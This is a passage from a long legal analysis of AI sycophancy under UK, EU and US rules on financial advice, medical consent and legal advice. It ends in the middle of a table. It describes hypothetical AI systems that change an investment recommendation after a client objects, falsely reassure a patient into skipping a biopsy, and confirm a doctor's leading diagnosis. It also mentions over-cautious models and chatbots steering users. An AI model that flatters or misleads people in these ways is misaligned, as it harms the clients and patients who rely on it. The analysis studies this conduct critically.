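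The risk score is harder to judge. The client's reply is some evidence that she is willing to take risks, so a small increase in her tolerance score might be reasonable, but a jump from 3 to 8 after one message is much harder to defend. UK firms must make sure their risk-profiling tools are fit for purpose, and identify and actively mitigate the tools' limitations. A tool that produces a higher score whenever clients object is partly measuring how persistent they are. Firms must also take steps to check that a client's information is consistent, and two very different scores within a few minutes are an obvious reason to ask more questions.

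The larger problem is that nothing she said affects her ability to bear losses. She is still 62 and still has £180,000. If the firm combines willingness and ability in a single score, her enthusiasm raises that score, and the AI can conclude that the share is suitable even with every fact about her finances correct. If the firm assesses them separately, the recommendation is unsuitable even if her tolerance really is 8 out of 10. Regulation Best Interest does not explicitly mention the ability to bear losses, but a broker who considers her financial situation, liquidity needs and time horizon should reach the same conclusion.

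An AI under pressure may also suggest a compromise, such as putting 40% of the pension, or £72,000, into the share. If the share price then halved, she would lose £36,000. That is less dangerous, but the firm still has to show that 40% is suitable, and the fact that it is a compromise doesn't show that. If no investment suits a client, a UK firm must not recommend one. If she would have to sell her existing funds to buy the share, the firm must also be reasonably able to demonstrate that the benefits of switching outweigh the costs.

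Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must have good grounds for a recommendation at the time it is made. How the share later performs does not by itself show whether the broker met this duty. The grounds must also be the broker's own. A firm that cannot explain why its AI changed the score from 3 to 8 probably has no reasonable basis for the recommendation, however confident the AI's wording.

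The client then receives a suitability report, which in the UK must outline how the advice fits her objectives, attitude to risk and capacity for loss, and must be fair, clear and not misleading. For advice under the separate chapter on pensions, it must also explain any possible disadvantages. These requirements should expose a bad recommendation, but a language model can write a persuasive report for almost any conclusion. A report that cites a risk score of 8 may look sound to a compliance officer who never sees the earlier score of 3. For insurance-based investments, UK firms must record any change they make to a client's risk tolerance, but the equivalent record-keeping list for other investments doesn't mention such changes.

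Flattery can continue after the purchase. Suppose the share falls by 30%, she is £43,200 down, and she asks whether she was right to buy it. An AI that praises her patience and advises her to hold is making another recommendation. Under FCA guidance, firms should assess suitability for advice to hold as well as to buy or sell. In the United States, a broker that has agreed to monitor the account may be responsible even for saying nothing. SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, notes that the rule then covers implicit recommendations to hold.

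The AI might instead have told her only that it was an exciting company and that she clearly had good instincts. A UK firm could then argue that it made no personal recommendation, which is advice to a particular person to take a particular step. The suitability rules might not apply, but the Consumer Duty still would. The FCA's guidance on the Duty says firms should not seek to exploit customers' behavioural biases, and praising a customer's instincts while she is considering a risky purchase comes close to doing that. However, under the guidance a firm need only do what a prudent firm would reasonably do, so a single ill-judged compliment would be weaker evidence of a breach than a pattern of them the firm had failed to look for.

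The Duty is also relevant when a UK firm offers "targeted support", a newer service that lets firms make suggestions to groups of customers with similar characteristics. The ordinary suitability rules do not apply to this service. A chatbot could easily exceed its limits, because the more it adapts a suggestion to one customer's circumstances and wishes, the more the suggestion resembles personal advice.

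### Clients who insist

These rules don't take away her right, as an adult, to take risks with her own pension. She can usually buy the share through a service that offers no advice, and her adviser may arrange the purchase after advising against it. Reichman's *FCA unveils three step process to deal with insistent clients* quotes an earlier FCA factsheet confirming that no rule prevents an adviser from doing this if the client insists.

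The FCA later added fuller guidance to its handbook. Under the FCA Handbook's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients*, a client is "insistent" if the firm has given a personal recommendation, the client decides to do something different, and the client wants the firm to arrange it. The firm should then explain four things clearly:

1. It has not recommended the transaction, which goes against its advice.
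2. The reasons why the transaction goes against that advice.
3. The risks of the transaction.
4. The reasons why the firm did not recommend it.

The firm should also get the client to acknowledge, in their own words where possible, that the transaction is against the firm's advice and is going ahead at the client's request. If an AI drafted the acknowledgement for the client to approve, it would lose much of its value, because the client would no longer have to state the disagreement themselves.

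This guidance is in the chapter on personal pensions, and chapter 9A has no matching section. A firm arranging the share purchase under chapter 9A would still have to act in the client's best interests and communicate fairly, so taking the same steps would be a sensible way to comply.

Sycophancy defeats the insistent-client process, because a client becomes insistent only if the firm maintains its advice when the client disagrees. In the pension case, the AI changed its recommendation after one objection, so the client never became insistent. She received no explanation of why the purchase was a bad idea, did not have to acknowledge that she was acting against advice, and on paper had followed a suitable recommendation.

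The firm loses its protection too. If it had maintained its advice and followed the guidance, it could show that the client knew the risks and made her own decision. Because its AI changed the advice to suit her, the firm is responsible for recommending the share. The FCA's guidance also covers firms that give further advice on the client's preferred transaction, such as how to carry it out. The firm should make clear that this further advice does not affect the conclusions of its original recommendation. That would be difficult with a chatbot that reconsiders its whole recommendation after every message.

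US law draws a similar line between accepting a customer's order and recommending a trade. In disciplinary cases under the older suitability rules, brokers sometimes argued that their customers had wanted to speculate. The SEC rejected that defence where the recommendation did not fit the customer's financial situation. Regulation Best Interest also applies to a broker's recommendations, so a customer can still place an unsolicited order for a share that the broker could not recommend to them.

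The objection has more force when the client's wishes and circumstances are hard to separate. Suppose she also mentions £1.5 million in other savings. A £72,000 loss would then be about 4% of her total wealth, and a recommendation that was reckless before might become defensible. The AI would be right to change its advice, because the savings are new information about her ability to bear losses. If she only repeats that she can handle such a loss, that shows little beyond how strongly she feels.

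Training an AI to refuse anything risky would also be a poor way to comply, since the Consumer Duty requires firms to support customers in pursuing their own objectives. Under the FCA's guidance, customers should be able to take responsibility for their decisions, and IR Global's *The new FCA Consumer Duty*, a guide from a network of advisory firms, notes that firms do not have to protect customers from every foreseeable harm. Customers who understand that an investment can lose money may still choose to buy it, and the over-cautious models in Powdthavee's fraud experiment would serve them badly.

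### Is an engagement target a conflict of interest?

Suppose a broker sets its product team a target for conversations per customer, and the team adjusts the AI using customers' ratings. The AI could become more agreeable without anyone at the firm intending it, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Regulation Best Interest defines a conflict of interest as an interest that might incline a broker, "consciously or unconsciously", to make a recommendation that is not disinterested. A firm's target for customer engagement with its AI fits that definition reasonably well if frequent conversations lead to more trades or keep customers from leaving. Because the definition covers unconscious influence, no one would have to prove that managers intended the AI to flatter people.

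The definition fits less well if the broker licensed a model that was already sycophantic. The developer's commercial interests may have shaped the model's behaviour, but the definition covers only the interests of the broker and its people. A broker that gains nothing from the flattery may have no conflict. It would still breach the care obligation if the AI's recommendations were not in customers' best interest.

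Even when the target is a conflict, the broker may have to do less about it than for a human salesperson. It has to disclose or eliminate all conflicts associated with its recommendations. But the separate duty to mitigate conflicts applies to those that create an incentive for "a natural person" at the firm, and an AI is not a natural person. A broker that replaces commissioned salespeople with a chatbot could therefore have fewer conflicts to mitigate. The duty might still apply if a product manager's bonus depends on engagement, but only if the bonus gave that person an incentive that affected recommendations.

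The care obligation provides some protection because brokers may not make recommendations that place their own interests ahead of the customer's. However, SIFMA notes that the SEC chose this wording over a stricter standard requiring advice "without regard to" the firm's interests. A broker may therefore benefit from a recommendation, as long as the broker does not put that benefit ahead of the customer's interest.

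That leaves the rules relying largely on disclosure, which may not work very well. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%, and telling them about the bank's financial interest made no difference. The experiment tested deliberate steering rather than agreement with the client, so it is only indirect evidence about sycophancy. If anything, disclosure seems less likely to help when the advice confirms what a client already believes.

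EU and UK investment firms face a stricter general rule. They must take steps to prevent or manage conflicts of interest, and may rely on disclosure only as a last resort. A firm that knew its engagement target was making the AI more agreeable would probably have to change the target or the AI.

An investing app can also influence clients without making a recommendation. Azish Filabi, Sophia Duffy and Steve Parrish call this "steering" in a paper summarised in the American College's *AI Financial Advice You Can Trust* (2026). They say an app's interface can influence customers' decisions by giving priority to whatever information keeps them engaged. They propose classifying investor tools by how they interact with people and influence decisions, so that regulators can see which tools the existing definitions miss.

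A sycophantic chatbot can steer a client in the same way. It might never recommend the share to the 62-year-old client, but it could keep showing her good news about the company because she responds to it. Regulation Best Interest would not apply to a broker's chatbot until something it said amounted to a recommendation. An investment adviser's fiduciary duty and the UK Consumer Duty both cover more than recommendations.

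The SEC tried to close this gap in 2023 by proposing rules for brokers and advisers that use predictive analytics and similar technology, including AI, when they interact with investors. Firms would have had to identify conflicts of interest in that technology and eliminate or neutralise the effect of any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. Disclosing those conflicts would not have been enough. The rules would have covered design features and other interactions as well as recommendations. Many firms objected that the proposal was broad enough to cover ordinary software. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

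The proposal would have applied to the broker with the engagement target much more easily than Regulation Best Interest does. It would have done less about a licensed model whose sycophancy did not benefit the firm, because it too addressed conflicts of interest. Its withdrawal left US brokers with rules written around recommendations, though it did not make conflicted advice lawful.

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, has a more basic doubt about applying a best-interest standard to AI. According to MIT CSAIL, he argues that AI models do not suffer consequences for their mistakes as human advisers do, and that without such accountability the principle "has no teeth". He also warns that a brokerage could instruct its model to favour products that earn commission. The lack of consequences for the model matters less when a regulated firm is responsible for its advice, since a regulator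 can fine the firm and discipline its managers. But the firm has to detect bad advice itself, because the risk of losing a career does not deter a model.

### What regulators have told firms about AI

Regulators have mostly told firms to apply the existing rules. In the United States, FINRA reminded brokers in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024) that its rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI. The notice mentioned concerns including accuracy, privacy and bias, but did not name sycophancy. The SEC's withdrawn proposal dealt with conflicts of interest rather than flattery as such.

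In its 2024 statement, ESMA expects firms to tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot, check the accuracy of the information going into AI systems, and monitor the advice that comes out. It also expects controls that align recommendations with each client's financial situation, objectives and knowledge. The statement lists over-reliance, opaque decisions, biased data and invented facts among the risks, but not sycophancy.

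That omission affects what firms are likely to test. ESMA wants them to test their systems in a range of market scenarios and stress-test them under extreme conditions. An AI could pass all of these tests and still give in to a client who asks three times. ESMA's general warning about misleading investment advice is broad enough to cover flattery, but a firm that used the statement as a checklist could easily overlook the problem.

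The FCA has been the most active of these regulators in 2026, though it has not changed its basic approach. Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025) reported the FCA's view that existing rules, including the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable, could deal with AI advice. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, also found in July 2026 that the overall framework "remains sound". In October, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, had ruled out pressing for new legislation despite the risks.

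Firms agreed with that approach but found it hard to apply old rules to new situations, and a parliamentary committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (19 October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from firms' trials. An analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identifies three main areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Sycophancy is not among them, but an AI that flatters a vulnerable customer into a bad investment would raise Consumer Duty concerns.

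Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned the FCA will act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. Firms are also moving closer to AI advice. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* lists support for financial advice among the uses firms were testing with the FCA in December 2025.

In November 2026 the FCA addressed agentic AI, which can take actions as well as answer questions. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms and their senior managers are still bound by their regulatory obligations when they use such systems. Agents make sycophancy more dangerous because they can shorten the time between the AI agreeing with a client and the client losing money.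 In the pension case, an agent could raise the client's score, recommend the share and place the order within a minute, unless the firm had made it wait for a person to review the change.

The clearest standard for flattering financial advice comes from outside government, in criteria for financial AI products published by Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation. The criteria mention sycophancy by name. If a user's plan carries material risk, the product should warn the user directly, without softening the warning to avoid conflict. The company behind it should also disclose whether and how it evaluated the product for sycophancy. These criteria are voluntary, but they describe the pension client's problem more precisely than ESMA's statement or FINRA's notice does. Her AI gave the right warning at first, and would have met the standard if it had repeated that warning when she objected.

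## Do the duty of candour and informed consent cover an AI that reassures patients?

Informed consent covers false reassurance from a hospital's AI fairly well, because patients have a right to learn the material risks before they decide, whoever explains them. The duty of candour covers much less, because its detailed requirements begin only when something has gone wrong in a patient's care and has caused harm or could cause it.

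Suppose a hospital in England offers patients an AI assistant that answers questions about their results. A scan has found a lump in a 58-year-old man's neck, and his consultant recommends a biopsy because the chance of cancer is about 1 in 10. The patient tells the assistant that he dreads needles and hopes to skip the biopsy. The assistant replies that the lump is almost certainly nothing and that waiting is reasonable, so he cancels the biopsy.

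Nine in ten patients with such a lump do not have cancer, so "probably nothing" would have been accurate. But a patient who hears "almost certainly" could easily think the risk was 1 in 100. If 200 such patients use the assistant in a year, about 20 have cancer. If a quarter of the 200 skip the biopsy after a reassuring answer, about five people go home with an undiagnosed cancer.

### What the patient needed to know

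The leading UK case on disclosing risks is the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it, because she believed women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The complication occurred and left the baby with severe disabilities. The court held that the obstetrician should have disclosed the risk and discussed a caesarean.

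This case established the UK test of material risk, under which a risk is material if a reasonable patient, or the particular patient, would find it significant. A patient's individual concerns count if the doctor knows or should know about them. The two cases involve similar percentages, but the UK Supreme Court refused to reduce materiality to a number. It also considered how serious the risk was, how it would affect the patient's life, and what the alternatives were. The biopsy case is easy on those factors because cancer is serious, early treatment often helps, and a biopsy is a fairly minor procedure.

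The man's dread of needles makes information about the biopsy more significant to him, such as how much it hurts and whether he can have an anaesthetic, but it doesn't make the chance of cancer less significant.

*Montgomery* concerned the risks of a treatment, whereas this patient turned down a test. The same reasoning probably applies, because the court relied on guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), the doctors' regulator, which included having no treatment among the options a doctor should explain. California's Supreme Court ruled directly on the refusal of a test in *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), where a woman had repeatedly declined a smear test and later died of cervical cancer. It held that her doctor had a duty to explain the danger of refusing.

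The similar test in some US states comes mainly from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In states that instead judge disclosure by doctors' customary practice, the man would need an expert to testify that doctors normally disclose this risk. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Informed Consent*, some states still let patients sue for battery, which is touching someone without consent, while Texas allows only negligence claims. In the EU, the details depend on each country's law.

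Under *Montgomery*, somebody at the hospital had to take reasonable care to make sure the man understood:

- that the chance of cancer was about 1 in 10;
- why the consultant recommended a biopsy, what it involved and what its own risks were;
- what could happen if he had cancer and waited;
- any reasonable alternative, such as another scan on a fixed date.

Doctors have more say over the last item. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* that responsible professional opinion determines whether an alternative is reasonable enough to need discussing. If no responsible specialist would wait with a lump like this, the assistant should not have presented waiting as a reasonable choice. If some would, the man still needed to know the risks of waiting.

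The hospital could not defend itself by pointing to a leaflet that gave the correct figure. The UK Supreme Court described the doctor's advisory role as a dialogue that leaves the patient able to decide, and held that bombarding patients with technical information or collecting a signature does not fulfil that role. A chatbot could be quite good at that dialogue, because there is time for every question. But the more a patient relies on the conversation, the more a flattering answer undermines what the leaflet explained.

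### Who failed, and was the refusal valid?

The assistant itself cannot be liable, so liability depends on whether the hospital or the consultant failed. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the taskforce's July legal statement, explains that an NHS trust using AI diagnostic tools keeps a "non-delegable" duty of care to its patients, meaning it remains responsible for the care even if it gives the work to someone else. The trust is also unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the tool was defective. A court would probably treat an assistant that discusses patients' results in the same way.

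If the consultant explained the 1-in-10 risk properly and had no reason to know what the hospital's assistant would tell the patient, she may have met her own duty, even though the assistant later undermined her explanation. If she left the explanation to the assistant, or saw that he had cancelled and did not ask why, she probably failed him too.

It is less clear whether his refusal was valid. A competent adult can refuse a biopsy for any reason, so nobody could have performed one against his will. But he did not make an informed decision, so the hospital can't use the cancellation as evidence that he accepted a 1-in-10 risk of cancer. Under English law, the refusal itself may be invalid. In *Re T* (1992), a woman refused a blood transfusion after staff reassured her that alternatives existed and that she would probably not need one. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could lawfully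 give her blood when her condition became critical. Her mother's influence was an important reason, but Lord Donaldson also said that misinforming a patient, even innocently, may invalidate a refusal. On that reasoning, the hospital would have to correct the assistant's answer and ask the man with the lump again.

If the assistant had talked him into the biopsy by playing down its risks, his consent would normally still defeat a claim for battery, because he knew in broad terms what the doctor was going to do. He would have to sue for negligence instead.

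He would also have to prove that he would have had the biopsy if he had known the true risk. The hospital's best evidence against him would be his message saying he hoped to skip it, which also prompted the assistant's flattery. He could answer that he cancelled only after the assistant reassured him. In *Montgomery*, the obstetrician's belief that informed women would choose a caesarean helped prove the patient's case.

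### When the duty of candour applies

England's statutory duty of candour is in Regulation 20 of a 2014 set of care regulations, which the Care Quality Commission (CQC) enforces. Scotland and Wales have separate versions. The duty followed an inquiry into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, which found serious failures of openness. It binds "registered persons", meaning care providers and their registered managers, according to CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers*. Medical Protection (2024), an organisation that supports doctors facing claims, notes that providers' staff are expected to cooperate.

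The detailed requirements apply to a "notifiable safety incident", which has to meet three conditions:

| Condition | The biopsy case |
|---|---|
| Something unintended or unexpected happened | Probably yes, since the hospital did not intend its assistant to understate the risk |
| It happened during care that CQC regulates | Yes, if the assistant was part of the hospital's diagnostic service |
| In a health professional's reasonable opinion, it caused or could cause death or sufficiently serious harm | Only if he has cancer and the delay made things worse |

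The first condition concerns the care itself, not its outcome. In an example from CQC's *Regulation 20* (2022), a heart operation goes exactly to plan but the patient has a stroke and dies, and the death is not notifiable. In another, a GP decides against an X-ray for a man with a painful foot and tells him he can put his full weight on it. The foot is broken, the fracture fails to heal and he eventually needs surgery. CQC treats the misdiagnosis as unintended, although the GP meant to give that advice. The GP example seems to weaken an argument that a hospital might base on the heart operation, that its assistant worked as designed.

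It also should not matter that no member of staff took part in the conversation. CQC accepts that a care-home resident's fall can be notifiable even if nobody saw it, because the home was providing care at the time.

The harm condition excludes most flattery. Nine in ten patients in the man's position have no cancer, so the false reassurance does them no physical harm, and CQC excludes near misses. Even if he does have cancer, the definition of severe harm excludes the natural course of an illness, so a doctor would have to separate the harm caused by the delay from the harm the cancer would have caused anyway. If the delay led to a longer hospital stay and significant harm, that would probably meet the condition.

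The hospital must then tell him in person, apologise, and give a true account of all the facts it knows. It must also explain what further enquiries it thinks appropriate, follow up in writing and keep records. These duties apply even if no one was at fault, and apologising is not an admission of liability. In this case a true account would have to include the assistant's answer, so a letter that mentioned only "a delay in diagnosis" would not be enough. The hospital could not leave the apology to the assistant, because a representative has to deliver it in person.

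These obligations start when the hospital becomes aware of the incident, which may take a long time because a patient who has received good news has no reason to complain. If the hospital later reviews its transcripts and finds patients whom the assistant harmed, the duty still applies, as it does to other incidents found in retrospective reviews. Providers already struggle with more ordinary cases. The UK government's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* lists inconsistent understanding of the duty and a lack of training among the problems.

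Regulation 20 also imposes a general duty to be open and transparent with patients about their care. *Updated guidance on meeting the duty of candour*, by the law firm Capsticks, points out that this duty has no harm threshold, so in principle it could cover flattery as soon as it happens. A hospital would find it difficult to call itself open if it didn't tell patients that it knew its assistant softened bad news. But the general duty doesn't specify which risks patients must be told about, so *Montgomery* gives a patient a much clearer standard for a single over-optimistic answer.

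### Honesty as a professional duty

Doctors have their own duty to be honest, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In its core code, *Good medical practice*, the GMC expects them to be honest in their communications and clear about the limits of their knowledge. In the United States, the American Medical Association (AMA) has a principle that physicians should "be honest in all professional interactions", quoted in *When is it ethically acceptable to lie to your patient?* (Saleh, 2019).

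These codes would plainly prohibit the consultant from telling the man that his lump was almost certainly nothing. They apply less clearly when software says it, because no doctor has been dishonest. The consultant is answerable under her code if she reads the transcript and lets the answer stand, but probably not if she never sees it. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* narrows this gap a little by asking doctors to discuss a technology's uncertainties and limitations with patients. A consultant who sends patients to the assistant should therefore warn them what it does badly, which she can do only if the hospital has told her.

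The GMC also requires doctors to report adverse incidents involving medical devices, including software, that put or could put someone's safety at risk. That wording is broad enough to cover near misses, which Regulation 20 does not. If the assistant counts as a medical device, a doctor who notices its false reassurance may have to report it even if the patient comes to no harm.

### Can reassurance be good care?

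A frightened patient may take in very little, and a doctor who recites every risk can do harm. Reassurance can also be correct. Some tests do more harm through false alarms than they prevent, and a good doctor will talk patients out of them.

Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, suggest going further by letting patients choose how an AI talks to them. They had GPT-4 write four conversations about the same breast cancer case, each in a different style. The paternalistic doctor recommends a treatment, and the informative one lays out the facts. The interpretive doctor helps the patient work out her own values, and the deliberative one discusses which values are worth pursuing. Zohny and colleagues also warn that such a system could reinforce patients' biases or manipulate them.

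Their demonstration shows how hard it is to separate style from substance. In the published extracts, the paternalistic doctor presses for a mastectomy and gives the main alternative a single sentence. The interpretive doctor learns that the patient is afraid of chemotherapy and summarises a plan that avoids it if possible, but the extract doesn't mention what she might lose by going without it. An AI could leave out something material by adopting a patient's preferred style.

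*When Patients Bring AI into the Exam Room*, advice from the US malpractice insurer Copic, shows how warmth and disagreement can go together. Copic suggests that doctors begin by acknowledging the thought a patient has put into the AI's suggestions. They can then explain why a test isn't appropriate, discuss the risks of overuse, and record the patient's informed refusal if there is one. The assistant could have taken a similar approach with the man with the lump, telling him that many people dread biopsies, that the odds were in his favour, and that a 1-in-10 chance of cancer was still a good reason to have the biopsy.

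The law does not require a doctor to discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that they would rather not hear them. The man never said that he didn't want to know the odds, but a sycophantic AI is likely to mistake a patient's hope for good news for a request not to be told.

The "therapeutic exception" also lets a doctor withhold a risk if they reasonably consider that disclosing it would be seriously detrimental to the patient's health. Ordinary worry about a needle would not meet that test. The UK Supreme Court called the exception limited and warned against abusing it. A doctor may not use it to stop a patient making a choice the doctor thinks unwise, which was roughly what Montgomery's obstetrician had done. Because the exception depends on a doctor's reasonable judgement about a particular patient, a hospital could hardly rely on it for a general instruction to keep anxious users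 calm.

American medical ethics is stricter. The AMA rejected "therapeutic privilege" in 2006 (O'Reilly, 2006, *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story*). Under its current opinion, *Withholding information from patients*, withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is unacceptable, except in an emergency when the patient can't make an informed decision. Doctors may give bad news in stages and should respect a genuine request not to hear it, but any delay needs a definite plan for full disclosure later. An assistant could follow that approach by asking the man how much he wanted to know and arranging a call with the consultant before he cancelled.

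The case for validation is strongest in mental health care. In *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), three psychiatrists who are otherwise scathing about chatbots accept that validation can be helpful supportive therapy for people with milder problems, but consider it extremely dangerous for people with severe ones, such as delusions or mania. A hospital that offers a supportive chatbot therefore needs a way to tell these two groups apart, and an agreeable conversation is a poor way to do it.

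### When the doctor's own tool agrees

Sycophantic AI advice can also affect patients through their doctors. Suppose a patient has a headache caused by a bleed on the brain, but the GP thinks it is a migraine. The GP describes the case to an AI and asks whether it agrees. The AI says that migraine fits very well, and the GP sends the patient home.

English courts would judge the diagnosis by *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997), which *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains. Under *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. *Montgomery* removed the *Bolam* test from the disclosure of risks but left it in place for diagnosis. A GP can therefore defend a diagnosis by showing that responsible colleagues would have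 made it, but a hospital can't defend the biopsy assistant on the grounds that other hospitals' assistants are equally reassuring.

The AI's agreement shouldn't add much to the GP's defence, because the GP told it what answer to expect. Suppose the GP's first diagnosis is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the AI agrees with 76 of those 80 but also with 18 of the 20 wrong diagnoses. The GP is then right in 76 of the 94 cases where the AI agrees, or 81%, which is only one percentage point higher than without the AI. If the AI had not seen the GP's diagnosis, and had matched the same 76 correct diagnoses but only 4 of the wrong ones, its agreement would have meant a 95% chance that the GP was right.

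These numbers are invented, but the problem is plausible. Ping and colleagues found that models abandoned correct answers more readily when the challenger claimed to be a physician. A GP who asks a leading question and treats the answer as independent confirmation may not have a method that is defensible under *Bolitho*. Asking the AI for a list of possible diagnoses before mentioning migraine would be easier to defend. The AI's agreement would not excuse skipping an obvious referral. Berz notes that courts applying *Bolitho* have examined failures to use available tests, and that a small chance of serious harm can make it illogical not to refer a patient.

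Two recent pieces of guidance on how doctors should use AI apply well to this case. In its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, tells clinicians always to check an AI's results before making a clinical decision. It expects disputes over whether the clinician applied their own judgement and whether they disregarded known limitations of the system. Sycophancy is now a well-documented limitation, so a claimant's lawyer could reasonably ask what the GP knew about it.

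Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians record why they used a chatbot, what prompt they gave it and why they agreed with the output. The prompt is the most revealing because it would show whether the GP had supplied the answer in it. Keeping no record may not help the GP. Berz argues that courts can draw adverse conclusions when a party fails to preserve information it controlled.

Doctors won't always be liable. If the GP used an approved tool sensibly and the AI was wrong, Clyde & Co expect the defence to argue that there was no negligence, which could leave the patient to consider a claim against the supplier. It may also become negligent not to use AI. The legal statement gives the example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours.

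### What medical bodies say about AI

The guidance mostly concentrates on responsibility and accuracy. The GMC holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. NHS Resolution's guidance, issued in September 2026, lists "drift", meaning changes in a model's performance over time, among the things to monitor. Neither mentions sycophancy. The Royal College of General Practitioners' position, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), doesn't mention it either. It calls for national guidance and clearer rules on liability.

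In the survey the college cites, 28% of GPs used AI. Of those who specified their uses, 28% relied on it to support clinical decisions, which suggests that about 8% of all GPs did so. American doctors appear to use AI much more. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2026 AMA survey in which 81% used it, though that figure covers any professional use.

The AMA adopted new policies in June 2026 that describe AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls for decision-support tools to give doctors enough information to judge the tools, which may include a grading of the medical evidence. A grading would help against flattery, because a doctor could see when the evidence for an agreeable answer was weak. It would help less if the AI chose only the evidence that supported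 the doctor's view.

British regulation may change more substantially. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices, published its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) in September, and the government has yet to respond to the recommendations. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants manufacturers, healthcare providers and professionals to share responsibility, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after a product goes into use. For the biopsy assistant, that could mean a contract in which the supplier promises to control specific risks, though the hospital would still have to know that flattery was a risk worth including.

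So far, few complaints have reached the professional regulators. Patient Safety Learning reports that the GMC received eight complaints in this new category in 2025, two of which led to investigations, and six more in the first half of 2026. These numbers are probably a poor measure of sycophancy, since patients rarely know what their doctor typed into a chatbot, and those who received false reassurance may not yet know it was false.

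Most of this guidance relies on human oversight, which is also weakest when an AI agrees with the doctor. In research for the GMC, described in Digital Health's *GMC study reveals doctors’ views on the use of AI in medicine*, many doctors said they felt confident about overriding an AI when necessary, but a doctor has no reason to override a tool that agrees with them.

Individual clinicians have been more direct about the problem. Lazarus (2026), a psychiatry professor, warns in *How artificial intelligence sycophancy distorts clinical decision-making* that patients may arrive with beliefs a chatbot has reinforced, and recommends asking about chatbots as routinely as about supplements. If someone at the hospital had phoned the man after he cancelled and asked about chatbots, they could have corrected the assistant's answer the same day.

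## How do the rules on legal advice treat an AI that takes the client's side?

A lawyer who passes on an AI's flattering view of a case can breach several professional duties at once, but those duties don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same view to a member of the public. In the United States, the chatbot may fall under the ban on unauthorised practice, which means doing a licensed profession's reserved work without a licence. But that ban depends on who gives the advice, and hardly at all on whether the advice is honest.

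### What lawyers owe their clients

A US lawyer's duties to exercise independent judgement and give candid advice come from the American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1. Under the commentary to Minnesota's version of the rule (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 2.1 Advisor*), a lawyer may try to keep up a client's morale and put advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits". A lawyer can therefore be kind about a bad case, as long as the client still learns that it is bad.

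The commentary also says that lawyers normally wait for a client to ask for advice, but may have to speak up unasked if they know the client is planning something likely to have serious legal consequences. An inexperienced client who asks only a technical question, such as how to file a claim, may also need to hear whether filing is a good idea.

The duties of competence and communication also call for candour. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) explains that a lawyer must pass on material information even if the client doesn't want to hear it. The rule on communication lets a lawyer delay bad news in uncommon circumstances, such as when the client would probably react rashly. This exception, like the therapeutic exception in medicine, wouldn't excuse a tool that softens bad news for everyone.

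The principles of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, require solicitors to act with independence, honesty and integrity, and in the best interests of each client. The SRA has no rule worded like Rule 2.1, but its code of conduct covers most of that rule's other requirements.

### A builder with a weak claim

Suppose a builder wants to sue a homeowner for $200,000 of extra work. He is certain she agreed to it on the phone. But the contract requires written approval for extra work, and two weeks after the call he emailed her to say they still needed to agree on a price.

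A builder's lawyer tells an AI tool that the homeowner agreed to the work by phone and asks how strong the builder's claim is. The tool accepts the builder's account and estimates his chance of winning at 70%. If the lawyer had uploaded the whole file and asked a neutral question, the estimate would have been 30%.

The homeowner then offers $60,000 to settle. Going to trial would cost the builder another $40,000, which he couldn't recover. With a 30% chance of winning, a trial is worth $20,000 to him on average (30% of $200,000, minus $40,000), so he should probably take the offer. At 70% it is worth $100,000, and the offer looks far too low. The decision changes at 50%, so even a moderate error by the tool could change it.

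The stakes are higher in most English civil courts, where the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs. If each side spent 40,000 and the loser paid for both, the trial would be worth 4,000 at a 30% chance of winning and 116,000 at a 70% chance.

The settlement decision belongs to the builder, but he is entitled to make it with an honest estimate. His lawyer could breach all of these duties by relying on the tool:

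| US model rule | Closest duty of a solicitor in England and Wales | How the tool could lead to a breach |
|---|---|---|
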